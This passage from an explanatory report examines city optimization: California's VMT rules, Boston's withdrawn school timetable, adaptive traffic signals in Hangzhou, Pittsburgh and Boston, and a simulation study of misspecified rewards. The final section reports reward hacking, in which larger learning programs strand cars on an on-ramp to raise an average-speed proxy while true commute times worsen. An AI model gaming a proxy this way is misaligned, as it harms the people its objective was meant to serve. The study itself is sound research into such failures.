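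Another difficulty is predicting how much a remedy such as free transit passes will reduce driving. Estimating a project's VMT is easier, and simpler than estimating delay, because it requires only the number and length of trips, not a simulation of each junction. Research for Caltrans reported that consultants thought practical methods for predicting reductions in driving might take some time to become standard. An agency could therefore approve a project because of a predicted reduction that never happens.

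The objection about rural projects is stronger. People in remote areas have few alternatives to driving, and some planners told Barbour and colleagues that remedies there were costly and might not work. The state's advisory lets rural areas outside metropolitan planning regions set limits case by case, which helps remote counties but not car-dependent suburbs inside those regions. The advisory also notes that homes clustered in a small town can require much less driving than isolated ones.

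VMT is also still a proxy. It counts a mile in an electric car the same as a mile in a gasoline car, so it will become a poorer guide to emissions as electric cars replace gasoline ones, though crashes and the loss of open land will still matter. VMT alone also can't distinguish a household that drives less because it lives near shops and jobs from one that drives less because it can't afford to go out.

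### The 2025 and 2026 changes

In 2025 a California appeals court made the rules less certain when it questioned, in *Cleveland National Forest Foundation v. County of San Diego*, whether agencies could apply the state's guidance uniformly to projects. The same year the legislature passed Assembly Bill 130, which simplified environmental review for some housing and created a new option for developers whose projects exceed the limit on vehicle miles traveled (VMT). They may be able to pay into a state fund that helps build affordable housing in places where residents drive less.

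The state published its guidance on June 30, 2026. It covers how to calculate payments and how to measure and verify reductions in driving, according to CEQA Developments' *AB 130's Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026). National Law Review's *Final Guidance Issued for AB 130 Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026) reports that access to the program is limited at first. The state must update the guidance at least every three years and begin making formal rules by January 2028, according to Nossaman's *CEQA Reform is Here*.

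The payments could help projects that have few other ways to reduce driving. Cox Castle's *Another Fee-Based Approach to CEQA Mitigation* warns that the law may add complexity unless developers know that the fee is reasonable and fully covers a project's impact. The environmental benefit is also uncertain because the edge homes will still produce long drives. To offset those drives, the fund must pay for homes that would not otherwise have been built, and the residents of the funded homes must drive as little as the state predicts.

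### What made correction possible

Critics could challenge level of service because its formula was public and anyone could work out how it treated a downtown project. They also had an alternative in VMT, which analysts already estimated for air pollution studies and long-range plans. California's climate targets gave legislators a reason to prefer VMT. The state controlled its own environmental rules, and no federal rule required a minimum grade. Without these conditions, the same evidence of harm might have changed little.

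Even so, California took seven years after the law was signed to replace the measure, and more than twenty after the checklist of the late 1990s. A 2009 revision of the checklist gave more attention to walking, cycling and transit, but cities continued to treat traffic delay as environmental harm. The new rules applied only to later projects, so they could not change the junctions that cities had already widened or the homes already built far from jobs.

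Delay remains useful for narrower tasks. In its guide to the law, the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE, 2021) recommends it for decisions such as signal timing, which software like Hangzhou's City Brain controls. Other states are reconsidering its wider use. For Ohio's transportation department, Weiss, Buckmaster and Carbee (2025) evaluated level of service as a basis for choosing road improvements and examined alternatives, including VMT.

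## Boston's school start times: an optimized schedule the city withdrew

Boston's school district reversed itself much faster than California did. In December 2017, it withdrew a computer-optimized timetable within weeks of announcing it, before it took effect. The district had wanted to spend less on buses, start school later for teenagers and distribute start times more fairly, and the timetable did well on all three.

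### Why start times affect the bus budget

In 2016 the district spent $120 million to bus nearly 30,000 students to about 230 schools, according to The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*. This was more than a tenth of its budget. To limit the cost, the district staggers school hours so one bus can serve up to three schools each morning.

Suppose three schools each need ten buses. If they all open at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they open at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same ten buses may be able to serve all three. The district then can't move the earliest school to 8:30 without finding ten more buses or giving another school the 7:30 start.

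About 74 percent of Boston's high school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later because puberty makes it hard to fall asleep early. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) cites research linking early starts to worse grades, depression and traffic accidents. Most of the city's start times dated from 1990, when it sorted schools into three tiers and promised to rotate them every five years, but it never did. Elementary schools in richer neighborhoods tended to start later, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time.

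Building the bus routes took ten people two months of overtime, so officials couldn't easily work out what a different timetable would cost, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. In 2017 the district held a contest for programs that could plan routes and start times. MIT professor Dimitris Bertsimas won it with his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

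### From bus routes to a timetable

Bertsimas and colleagues' routing program assigns students to stops within walking distance, then links the stops into trips that respect each bus's capacity and a maximum riding time. It builds several sets of trips for each school, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that as many buses as possible can go on to serve another school. The best set for one school may be bad for the district, because a long trip can make a bus too late for its next one. In simulated districts, the routes needed 20 percent fewer buses when the program had two sets per school to choose from instead of one.

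To choose start times, they used a decision variable for each school *S* and each permitted time *t*. It equals 1 if school *S* starts at time *t* and 0 if it does not, and each school must have exactly one start time. With ten permitted times for each of 125 schools, there would be 10<sup>125</sup> possible timetables, far too many to plan routes for each. The team therefore needed a proxy for the cost of buses. For any two trips that one bus could make in succession, the proxy is

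*c* = −(*M* − Δ) / *M*

where Δ is the time between the end of one trip and the start of the next, and *M* is the longest acceptable gap. The cost is zero if the gap is longer than *M* or if the bus can't make both trips. If *M* is 30 minutes, a gap of 6 minutes has a cost of −0.8 and a gap of 24 minutes has a cost of −0.2. Lower is better, so the proxy favors start times that let a bus go almost directly from one school's trip to another's. Adding up these costs over all the trips of two schools gives a cost for that pair of schools at any pair of start times.

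When the team optimized the proxy, too few schools received early or late starts, so the district would have needed more buses. The team corrected this by adding a reward for spreading schools across the morning. They could also test the proxy by running the routing program on a finished timetable and counting the buses.

Bus costs were only one of the goals. The program searched for the timetable with the lowest value of

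*w*<sub>1</sub>*C*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*C*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>C<sub>n</sub>*

where each *C* is the timetable's total cost on one goal and each *w* is the weight on that goal. It changed the start times of a few randomly chosen schools while holding the rest fixed, and repeated this until it found no more improvements. This usually produces a good timetable but does not guarantee the best one.

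The district chose the goals and the weights. It first surveyed parents and staff, who scored each start time between 7:00 and 9:30, but they disagreed so much, even within a single school, that officials gave up on maximizing average satisfaction. After further consultation, officials settled on four goals, to be achieved equitably: fewer high school students starting before 8:00, fewer elementary students leaving after 4:00, better times for schools with many special education students, and lower transportation costs. The MIT team used its program to explore tens of thousands of trade-offs and recommend scenarios, from which officials chose a timetable.

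### Large gains and large changes

The timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 percent to 6 percent, and the share of elementary students leaving after 4:00 from 33 percent to 15 percent. *From School Buses to Start Times* put the savings at up to $18 million. A later paper, *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, put them at $12 million a year and reported that 85 percent of schools would have had new start times, with a median change of one hour.

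The schedule's racial effects would have depended on a child's age. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that, across all grades, about 54 percent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular hour. Under the old timetable, 39 percent of white students started in that hour, and they were the only group for whom it was the most common. Elementary students fared differently, and GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reports the proportions starting before 8:00.

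| Elementary students | Starting before 8:00, old timetable | Starting before 8:00, new timetable |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | Just under half |
| Black | 31% | Just under half |
| Latino | 27% | Just under half |

The new timetable would have closed the racial gap by giving early starts to more young children in every group. The share starting early would have risen by nearly 40 percentage points among white children and roughly 20 points among Black and Latino children. A Black family with a teenager would probably have benefited, but one with a seven-year-old might well have been worse off, at least until the child reached high school.

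### The protests

The School Committee, the district's governing board, unanimously approved the new policy in December 2017. Some families then learned that their school's start time would move from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m. the following autumn. Some schools would have let out at 1:30 p.m. Parents with children at different schools faced as many as three bus schedules.

More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and about 80 people testified against the timetable. Parents carried signs such as "Families over algorithms". The Henderson, a school that teaches children with and without disabilities together, would have started much earlier. A critic in WBUR's *BPS reschedules start times, parents push back* (2017) asked whether anybody had considered leaving the school out. Helping special education students was one of the official goals, but improving the average for a group of schools doesn't protect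 every school in it.

On December 22 Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the timetable. The Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) quotes his letter, which said the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". Boston's parents won without going to court, unlike the New York residents who had sued to stop the fire-company closures and lost. The Boston parents could see exactly how the timetable would affect them, and they had months to object before it took effect.

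### Did the objective leave out disruption?

The program could have taken disruption into account with only a penalty for each school that rises with the difference between its old and new start times. *From School Buses to Start Times* lists "limiting change from the current bell times" among the goals that the team explored with the district. According to The Regulatory Review, administrators told the School Committee that other goals had taken priority over "minimizing overall change in the system", so they knew about disruption and gave it little or no weight.

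It would also have mattered how the penalty for changing a school's start time grew with the size of the change. If it rose in proportion, moving one school by two hours would count the same as moving two schools by one hour each. If it rose with the square of the change, the two-hour move would count twice as much (2² = 4, against 1² + 1² = 2), so the program would avoid the extreme shifts that angered parents most. The team could also have limited the 1:30 dismissals directly and penalized awkward combinations of times at schools that shared many siblings.

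The district would still have had to decide how large these costs should be. The survey asked which start times people liked, not how hard a change would be for them. The district's data also lacked local knowledge, such as a parent's shift hours or the fact that a grandmother was free only after three. The team could test its proxy for bus costs by counting buses, but it had no similar test for the burden on families.

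Part of that burden was financial. Parents argued that earlier dismissals would make them pay for more after-school care, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017). Suppose, as an invented example, that a child needs one more hour of care on each of 180 school days, at $10 an hour, or $1,800 a year. If about 6,700 children needed that hour, their families would together pay about as much as the $12 million estimate of the district's savings. Some families would have saved on care before school, so the net cost could have been smaller. The district's budget would have shown the savings on buses but not these changes in families' costs.

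### Did privileged families defeat a fairer timetable?

Joi Ito, then a professor at MIT, signed an op-ed that criticized the timetable and blamed the city's politics for it instead of the algorithm. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he describes how he began to doubt the protesters' case after the MIT team showed him a photograph of them. Nearly all the protesters were white, although about 85 percent of the district's students were not. He came to think that the timetable was better for most people, and that families who were happy with it had probably paid less attention.

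Other evidence supports him. White children and wealthier neighborhoods had the best elementary start times, so they had the most to lose. Team members noticed that most critics at the School Committee meeting came from wealthier areas. Schools with more disadvantaged students had returned fewer surveys, so officials had heard less from poorer families from the beginning. Withdrawing the timetable left the old inequalities in place, as Chang acknowledged.

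But a photograph of a protest shows only the objectors who had the time and confidence to attend. Parents and teachers in Mattapan and Dorchester also told officials that the changes would make it harder to care for children, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice opposed the timetable because poorer households have less flexibility to adjust. The decision was "not racially equitable", according to a civil rights statement reproduced by the parents' group QUEST. The district acknowledged in its own equity statement that change might be especially hard for lower-income families.

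These groups judged fairness differently from the district, which wanted each racial group to have an equal share of good and bad start times. They asked whether families could cope equally well with a bad one. A lawyer who works from home and a hospital cleaner on a fixed shift may both have a child who gets out of school at 1:30, but the cleaner could lose her job over it.

Wealthier white parents probably made the protest louder and harder for the mayor to ignore, but their self-interest doesn't explain why civil rights groups objected too. The new timetable was designed without accounting for the disruption it would cause, which explains both groups' objections. The old timetable wasn't necessarily better, since teenagers would have benefited from later starts for years, while much of the disruption would have been temporary. Nobody measured how families at different incomes would have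 managed, so it isn't possible to tell from the evidence whether the new timetable would have helped poor families overall.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor who wrote both articles in The Regulatory Review, thinks the algorithm became a scapegoat for anger about sudden change. She suggests that families might have accepted a version that gave more weight to stability, although it would have been less equitable. The district had asked about 10,000 people what they valued, but it never let them try the model and see how different weights would affect their own schools. Bertsimas and colleagues, however, wrote that the method lets leaders avoid "the political whims of special interest groups" and follow a standard the community has agreed on. Boston's residents had agreed on broad goals, but not on how much disruption to accept for them.

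### What happened to the timetable and the buses

Boston's 2017 timetable never took effect, a failure that *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) attributes to people feeling excluded. Delarue and Martin later took a different approach with San Francisco's schools. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) presents an interactive method for choosing school hours. Principals, parents and transportation staff could explore the trade-offs before settling on a schedule, according to *Let's Have a Conversation*. San Francisco adopted new hours and saved more than $5 million, according to Darden Ideas to Action's *Optimization for school schedules*. The two cities differ in many ways, so the tools may not be the only reason for San Francisco's success, but its experience shows that a district can optimize its start times and keep enough public support to use them.

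Boston did use the routing program, beginning in 2017. The program found routes that needed 530 buses, compared with 650 under the manual plan. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year to make the transition smoother. This saved almost $5 million a year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Two years later the district was running around 620 buses and had cut nearly 400 trips, according to The 74. Families had less reason to protest because the new routes saved money without changing school start times.

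In 2026 parents were still complaining about late buses. The Dorchester Reporter's *LATE BUSES, LOST TIME* (2026) describes a service with roughly 600 routes and 750 buses that had missed its goal of 95 percent on-time arrival. One bus to the Curley school in Jamaica Plain was late more than 150 times in the previous school year. Officials partly blamed staff shortages, mechanical problems and winter weather, and said many delays had eased after they consolidated routes and hired new drivers. The MIT program treated travel times as known in advance, although the team added 10 or 15 minutes at each school to absorb some delays.

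The district can fine its bus contractor, Transdev, $500 each time a bus is more than an hour late or doesn't appear, according to WBUR's *Boston school bus vendor hit with nearly $70K fine* (2026). Riders on the Curley bus missed up to 1,933 minutes of class over the year, an average of less than 13 minutes per late arrival. A bus can therefore be late on most school days without incurring the fine.

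## Hangzhou's City Brain: software that sets traffic signals

Unlike Boston's timetable program, which produced a plan that officials could accept or reject, Alibaba's City Brain software changes traffic lights by itself in Hangzhou, a city in eastern China. It is closer than any of the earlier cases to an AI optimizer controlling part of a city, but its direct control is mostly limited to how many seconds each light stays green.

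### From cameras to green lights

The project began in 2016, before Hangzhou hosted the G20 summit. Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, became its chief architect, and more than a dozen companies volunteered to help. *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a report for the United Nations agency on cities, describes the problem the project was meant to solve: cameras recorded traffic all day, but the lights at the same junctions followed preset programs, partly because departments did not share their data.

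City Brain's software measures traffic from camera video and other vehicle data, predicts how it will develop, and chooses signal timings to suit the forecast. It then observes the result and adjusts again. Engineers call this adaptive signal control because the timings follow measured traffic instead of a fixed schedule. *City brain* (2019), a technical paper on the platform, describes a similar sequence of recognition, prediction, and intervention.

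A similar system in Beijing's Tongzhou district changes how it controls signals as traffic varies through the day, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. When traffic is light, it adjusts the signals at each junction to the cars there. As traffic builds, it links the signals along a road into a "green wave". In rush hour it coordinates the signals across a whole area and diverts some traffic around the edge.

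A green wave depends on the offset, the time between one light turning green and the next:

offset = distance / speed

If two junctions are 400 meters apart and cars travel at 40 kilometers an hour, the second light should turn green 36 seconds after the first. Cars going the other way may then meet a red light, so someone has to decide which direction matters more. Ramp signals involve a similar choice. They keep an elevated road moving by holding cars back at its entrance, but the queue forms on the street below.

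City Brain can also clear a route for an ambulance by coordinating the lights ahead of it. In an October 2018 field test in Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district, an ambulance passed 21 traffic lights on a 7-kilometer trip and arrived in about 14 minutes instead of nearly half an hour, according to Li (2018), *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'*. China Daily filed the article under "Advertorial", and one staged trip is weak evidence of what happens in ordinary emergencies. Alibaba Cloud says on its product page, *City Brain*, that emergency response times in the district fell by half, with rescue vehicles arriving 7 minutes sooner.

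City Brain changes the signals automatically on the roads it controls. It also detects crashes in camera footage, but police officers still go to the scene. In the earlier table of control, the signals fall under systems that act within set limits, and crash detection falls under systems that only inform.

### What the controller tries to improve

A signal controller needs an objective it can calculate every few seconds. The usual choices are delay, queue length and throughput (the number of vehicles that get through the junction), and they can lead to different decisions.

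Suppose a busy main road crosses a side street where one car is waiting. A controller that maximizes throughput may never stop the main road, because switching the lights wastes several seconds and lets only one more car through. This would be a simple case of reward hacking. A controller that minimizes total delay is more likely to switch, because every second the car waits adds to the total. Engineers can prevent an endless wait under either objective by limiting how long a light stays red.

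Queue length is easier to measure than delay, because a camera can count stopped cars. But a controller that always serves the longest queue may send cars into a street that is already full. Max-pressure control avoids this by comparing the queues on both sides of the light:

pressure = cars waiting at the light − cars queuing on the street they would enter

If 12 cars are waiting to enter a street where 10 are already queued, the pressure is 2. If 6 cars are waiting to enter an empty street, the pressure is 6, so they go first even though their queue is shorter. *Real-time traffic signal optimization for urban mobility*, a study with an application to Kuwait City, compares this rule with fixed timings, a delay-based rule and a hybrid in a simulated grid of 16 junctions.

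Researchers also use traffic data from Hangzhou to test new controllers. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (2025) scores its controller on travel time, queue length and waiting time in a simulation of 16 Hangzhou junctions. *CityLight* (2024) extends signal control to networks of up to tens of thousands of junctions and reports an 11.68 percent improvement in throughput. These quantities all describe vehicles. Alibaba also advertises gains in vehicle speed and travel time from its signal control in Hangzhou, which suggests, but does not prove, that City Brain has a similar objective.

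### The wait at the curb

A controller that counts only vehicles can improve its score while making people wait longer overall. Suppose that the green light on a main road is about to end when eight cars approach, with a gap in traffic behind them. The controller can extend the green by 15 seconds. Each of the eight cars would then avoid a wait of about 35 seconds, but four cars on the side street would wait 15 seconds longer. The change in vehicle delay is

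(4 × 15) − (8 × 35) = −220 seconds

so the controller extends the green. Now suppose that 30 people outside a train station are waiting to cross the main road. The extension costs them 15 seconds each, or 450 seconds in total. If each car carries 1.5 people, the people in cars save a total of 330 seconds. The extension therefore wastes 120 seconds of people's time, although the record of vehicle delay shows an improvement.

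With only ten pedestrians, the same extension would save time overall. It would also be worthwhile with 30 pedestrians if one of the eight vehicles were a bus with 50 passengers. A city that wanted the controller to recognize these differences could tell it to minimize

*J* = *D*<sub>v</sub> + *wD*<sub>p</sub>

where *D*<sub>v</sub> is the total delay to people in vehicles, *D*<sub>p</sub> is the total delay to people on foot, and *w* is the weight on a pedestrian's time. In the train station example, the controller extends the green if *w* is below about 0.73. No traffic data can determine the right value, because it depends on whether a minute in the rain should count for more than a minute in a car.

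Boston faced a similar choice when Google's software recommended changes to its signals. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former chief of streets, explains that a longer signal cycle near a train station might help traffic but would make pedestrians, the main users of the street there, wait longer. Engineers had to consider this themselves because the software did not account for it.

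Boston also gives people at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot crosswalk, no matter how heavy the traffic is. This protects slow walkers, but a controller can meet this minimum and still make people wait longer for the crossing phase to begin, unless the city also limits the wait.

Engineers can write controllers that favor pedestrians. *Pedestrian signal timing can be improved through control strategies at intersections*, from NITC, a transportation research center in Portland, Oregon, describes a pedestrian priority algorithm that researchers tried in Portland, Mesa and Flagstaff, the latter two in Arizona. The algorithm changes a signal's strategy under certain traffic conditions, and it reduced pedestrian delay in the field. One of the researchers stressed that no single strategy suits every city, or even every time of day.

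### What the 15 percent gain covers

Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* gives the most specific traffic figure for Hangzhou, reporting that average speeds rose by 15.3 percent on roads where City Brain controlled the lights at 128 junctions. At the higher speed, a car covers the same distance in 13.3 percent less time. The article does not state who measured the speeds, what baseline they used, or what happened on nearby roads.

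Other sources give similar figures. Alibaba Cloud reports that speeds rose 15 percent on roads with automated signals in Xiaoshan, and Wang and colleagues report that traffic efficiency improved by about 15 percent in pilot zones. These may not be separate measurements, and neither source is independent, because Alibaba sells the system and Wang founded the project. *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou* (Guo and Leong, 2025), an outside case study, also finds gains in pilot corridors.

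The pilot figures may also be too narrow in scope, because they could miss longer waits on side streets that lost green time.

A citywide measure avoids this problem but makes the cause of any change harder to identify. Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* says that Hangzhou went from the fifth most congested city in China in 2016 to the 57th in 2018, and credits City Brain with much of the improvement. But a city's rank also depends on how traffic changes in other cities, and a new metro line or limits on driving could have the same effect as better signals.

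Nanchang, another Chinese city with a City Brain, ended its license-plate restrictions on driving in 2020 after 11 years. Wang and colleagues report that average speeds rose from 31.9 kilometers an hour in 2019 to 38.0 in 2022, while the number of registered vehicles grew by 26.5 percent. The increase in speed is encouraging, but the city's congestion index fell only from 1.31 to 1.27. China's Covid-19 controls also restricted travel during 2022, so 2022 is a poor comparison with 2019.

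The ITU's reported gains for Tongzhou, a 15.6 percent rise in speed and a 32.5 percent fall in travel time on major roads, do not match. Over the same distance, a 15.6 percent rise in speed would cut travel time by only 13.5 percent, so the two figures must cover different trips or use different methods of averaging.

Wang and colleagues cite a study in *Nature Communications* that found that data-driven signals cut peak travel times by 11 percent in China's 100 most congested cities. A gain of 10 to 15 percent on Hangzhou's pilot roads is therefore plausible, but the evidence does not show how much the whole city gained.

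It is also unclear how long such gains would last. Wang and colleagues emphasize that when Hangzhou had about 3 million vehicles, only about 300,000 were on the road at peak times, and conclude that the city needs to manage far fewer cars than are registered there. But if faster traffic led people to drive just one in ten of the parked cars at peak times, an extreme case of induced demand, the number on the road would nearly double.

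### Surtrac in Pittsburgh

The evidence is better for Surtrac, an adaptive signal system that Carnegie Mellon University developed in Pittsburgh. Each junction plans its own signal timings, without a central controller. It uses cameras or radar to detect approaching vehicles, and forecasts from neighboring junctions of the traffic heading its way. This is closer to Hayek's idea of leaving decisions to the "man on the spot", although every junction still follows the objective that Surtrac's designers chose.

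The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (2013) describes a pilot of Surtrac at nine junctions in the East Liberty area. Testers timed drives along the 12 busiest routes in March 2012, with the old signals, and again in June, with Surtrac. The table shows the average changes.

| Time of day | Travel time | Number of stops | Waiting time |
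|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | −30% | −29% | −48% |
| Midday | −33% | −53% | −50% |
| Afternoon rush | −23% | −9% | −36% |
| Evening | −18% | −35% | −28% |

Traffic was about 5 percent heavier in June, so lighter traffic cannot explain the improvement. Some routes did worse at certain times of day, generally the ones the old timings had favored, so Surtrac was partly moving green time from some drivers to others. The study was Carnegie Mellon's own, and the timed drives did not measure delays to pedestrians or to drivers on quieter routes.

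After Surtrac expanded to 23 junctions on Baum Boulevard and Centre Avenue, researchers compared traffic with the system on and off, including on the cross streets. This is a better design than comparing traffic in March with traffic in June. With Surtrac on, drivers made fewer stops and traveled faster on several stretches, but midday speeds on Centre Avenue fell.

Surtrac initially served pedestrians less well. Its lead developer, Stephen Smith, explained that the system plans the most efficient way to move "all the vehicles it sees" at each junction. *CMU, Pittsburgh's Surtrac program aims to ease traffic congestion* (Daniels, 2015) reports that pedestrians complained about confusing walk-light timing after Pittsburgh installed the system near the Bakery Square development, and the city had to adjust it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes an upgrade, under way in 2020,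 about eight years after the pilot, that coordinates the traffic lights with walk signals to give people much more time to cross. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* lists these "pedestrian friendly extensions" among the upgrade's main purposes.

### Green Light in Boston

Google's Green Light takes a more cautious approach because it only recommends changes. It is also cheaper to start. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that the most widely used adaptive systems cost tens of thousands of dollars per junction, while Green Light uses traffic data that Google already collects through Maps. The software infers how a junction's lights behave from the movements of cars, then looks for better timing. Google Research's *Green Light* reports that the program is in more than 100 cities, and that local engineers review each recommendation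 and receive an analysis of its effects a few weeks after adopting it.

The changes are usually small. Boston lengthened the green by seven seconds at one light and three seconds at another nearby, according to Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025). The city worked with INRIX, a traffic data company, and found that delay fell by an average of 13.5 percent and unnecessary stops by 20 percent at newly retimed junctions, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*.

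Franklin-Hodge gives a similar average of 13 percent, after the city tried recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signals. He adds that engineers reversed the changes at about a third of those locations because they didn't help or did harm. If the 13 percent covers only the changes the city kept, the average gain across every junction it tried was closer to 9 percent. Some of the opportunities came from broken vehicle detectors or wrongly configured signals, so part of the benefit came from finding faults rather than improving timings that already worked.

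Google's headline figures are less reliable than Boston's. Google estimates potential reductions of up to 30 percent in stops and 10 percent in emissions, based on early averages from coordinated junctions. Its emissions model treats all traffic as a single type of vehicle.

Green Light can coordinate neighboring signals, but it does not analyze a whole network. Franklin-Hodge warns that improving one junction could move its queue to another with less room, where waiting cars would block the crossing. Boston's average covers only the retimed junctions, so it would exclude any such harm at other junctions.

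### Shanghai's 33,000 junctions

Shanghai's system is much larger. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025) describes a police system that monitors traffic and diagnoses common problems across 33,000 junctions, but that figure does not count signals that AI controls. In January 2026 the police said that an AI congestion model in use at 360 junctions had raised average speeds by 12.9 percent, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026).

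The model learned partly from frontline police officers and signal experts. This is an attempt to give software some of the local knowledge that mid-century planners ignored, although officers know the street mainly from managing traffic.

In April 2025, the system lengthened the green light for east-west traffic at the junction of Wanhangdu Road and Yuyuan Road and shortened it for north-south traffic. Average vehicle speed rose by 14.4 percent and stops per vehicle fell by 10.6 percent, even though traffic grew by 3.3 percent. Pedestrians usually cross the east-west road while north-south traffic has a green light, so the change may have given them less time to start crossing. The city's account gives results only for vehicles.

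### Beyond traffic

City Brain has spread to other services. In 2017, Hangzhou set up an agency to manage the city's data, and a 2018 version of City Brain linked several departments. Drivers can now leave parking lots without stopping at a barrier, then pay later. Another program aims to let tourists check in to a hotel in 30 seconds.

Hangzhou launched City Brain 3.0 on March 31, 2025, with DeepSeek-R1, a large language model from a local company. China Daily's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) lists virtual assistants for police paperwork, mental health and medical insurance, along with a system that monitors geological surveys. None of the listed uses involves traffic signals, so the launch is not evidence that a language model controls the city's traffic lights.

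Wang has much larger ambitions. He asks whether a city could support high-quality development with 10 percent of the resources it uses now, and compares the city to a living organism that needs a brain to coordinate it. Le Corbusier also wanted to organize the city as a whole. But Wang and colleagues write that a city has its own mechanisms and is not just a vessel for imposed ideas, a view closer to Jacobs's. In practice, City Brain's services are mostly separate programs that share data, and the ones described so far do not decide what to demolish or where people may live.

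The shared data creates a different risk, because the equipment that collects it can also help the police track people. HackerNoon's *Alibaba linked up a city's worth of security cameras with AI* describes City Brain as combining data from every camera in a city's security system. A signal controller needs a count of waiting cars, but not their owners' identities. Shanghai's traffic system combines records of accidents and violations, and its drones photograph license plates. Green Light uses anonymized location data, so a city can improve its signals without connecting its security cameras. Guo and Leong list data governance and public trust among City Brain's continuing challenges.

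It is also harder to hold anyone accountable when the lights change automatically. In Boston, an engineer has approved each Green Light change and can undo it. In Hangzhou, a pedestrian who finds a crossing slower than before would need to know whether the software, the police or a fixed rule was responsible. Figures on average vehicle speed would not help them make a case.

### Why signals suit optimization

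Signal timing is still one of the safest city tasks to give to an optimizer, because each action is small and easy to reverse. A badly timed light may annoy thousands of people, but the city can restore the old timing, whereas the families of Boston's West End could not get their neighborhood back. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (2026) reports that an AI agent at 19 junctions in Beijing's Haidian district can extend green lights by 1 to 15 seconds during congestion.

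The old timings are often not very good either. Google researchers examined changes to signal plans in ten cities with more than 9,900 junctions in total and found that many of the changes increased delay. An imperfect optimizer could still improve on this if someone checks the results.

But a city will reverse a harmful change only if it measures the harm. Green Light's reports let Boston find changes that failed to help drivers. A change that helped drivers but made pedestrians wait ten seconds longer could pass the same check unless an engineer rejected it first. Some effects are also hard to reverse. A pedestrian who gives up on a long red light and steps into traffic may be hit. And if people respond to years of longer waits by driving, as many did in Brasília, they may keep driving after the city restores the old timings.

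## Simulated traffic: learning systems given the wrong reward

Hangzhou's published figures don't show whether faster traffic made anything else worse. Researchers can check this in a simulation because they define both the true goal and the proxy the program is trained on. Pan and colleagues did this for traffic, epidemic control, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained programs on flawed proxies, then scored them on the true goal.

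### The blocked on-ramp

The traffic experiments used Flow, which extends a popular road simulator called SUMO. Most of the simulated cars follow a standard formula for human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. A learning program drives the rest. For each car it controls, the program receives the position and speed of that car and the cars immediately ahead and behind, and sets the car's acceleration. In one layout, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. In another, 10 to 20 human-driven cars and up to four controlled ones pass through a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

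The true goal was short commutes with little acceleration. In one experiment on the merging layout, the proxy replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars. Programs with small neural networks merged, slowing the highway traffic slightly. Programs with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the highway drivers, who greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars. It also raised the average commute time, because the cars on the ramp were stuck there.

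An invented example shows why this raises the score. Ten cars on a highway and one on the ramp can all travel at 25 meters a second. If the ramp car stops, the other ten can travel at 30, which raises the average over all eleven from 25 to 27.3. Over 1.5 kilometers, the ten drivers save 10 seconds each, or 100 seconds in total. The stopped car never arrives, so its delay exceeds that saving after 100 seconds.

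With *N* cars, stopping one of them raises the average speed whenever

*v*′ / *v* > *N* / (*N* − 1)

where *v* is the speed of every car if all of them keep moving, and *v*′ is the speed of the others once one has stopped. With 3 cars, the others must go more than 50 percent faster. With 11 cars they need just over 10 percent, and with 101 cars just over 1 percent. The larger the majority, the less each of its members has to gain for the average to favor stranding someone.

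### Larger networks, worse results

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. They tested four traffic proxies.

| Flaw in the traffic proxy | Worse on the true goal? | Sudden change in behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
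| Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

In the last three cases, programs above a certain size adopted a different strategy, and their proxy scores jumped while their true scores fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call this abrupt change a phase transition. The true score also fell when they let a traffic program of fixed size choose its acceleration more finely, though its proxy score stayed about the same.

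Five of the study's nine proxies led to worse true outcomes, four of them suddenly. The other four were flawed but did little harm. In the video game, for example, one proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was to score points. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. A wrong objective therefore does not always produce a bad result, even with a stronger optimizer.

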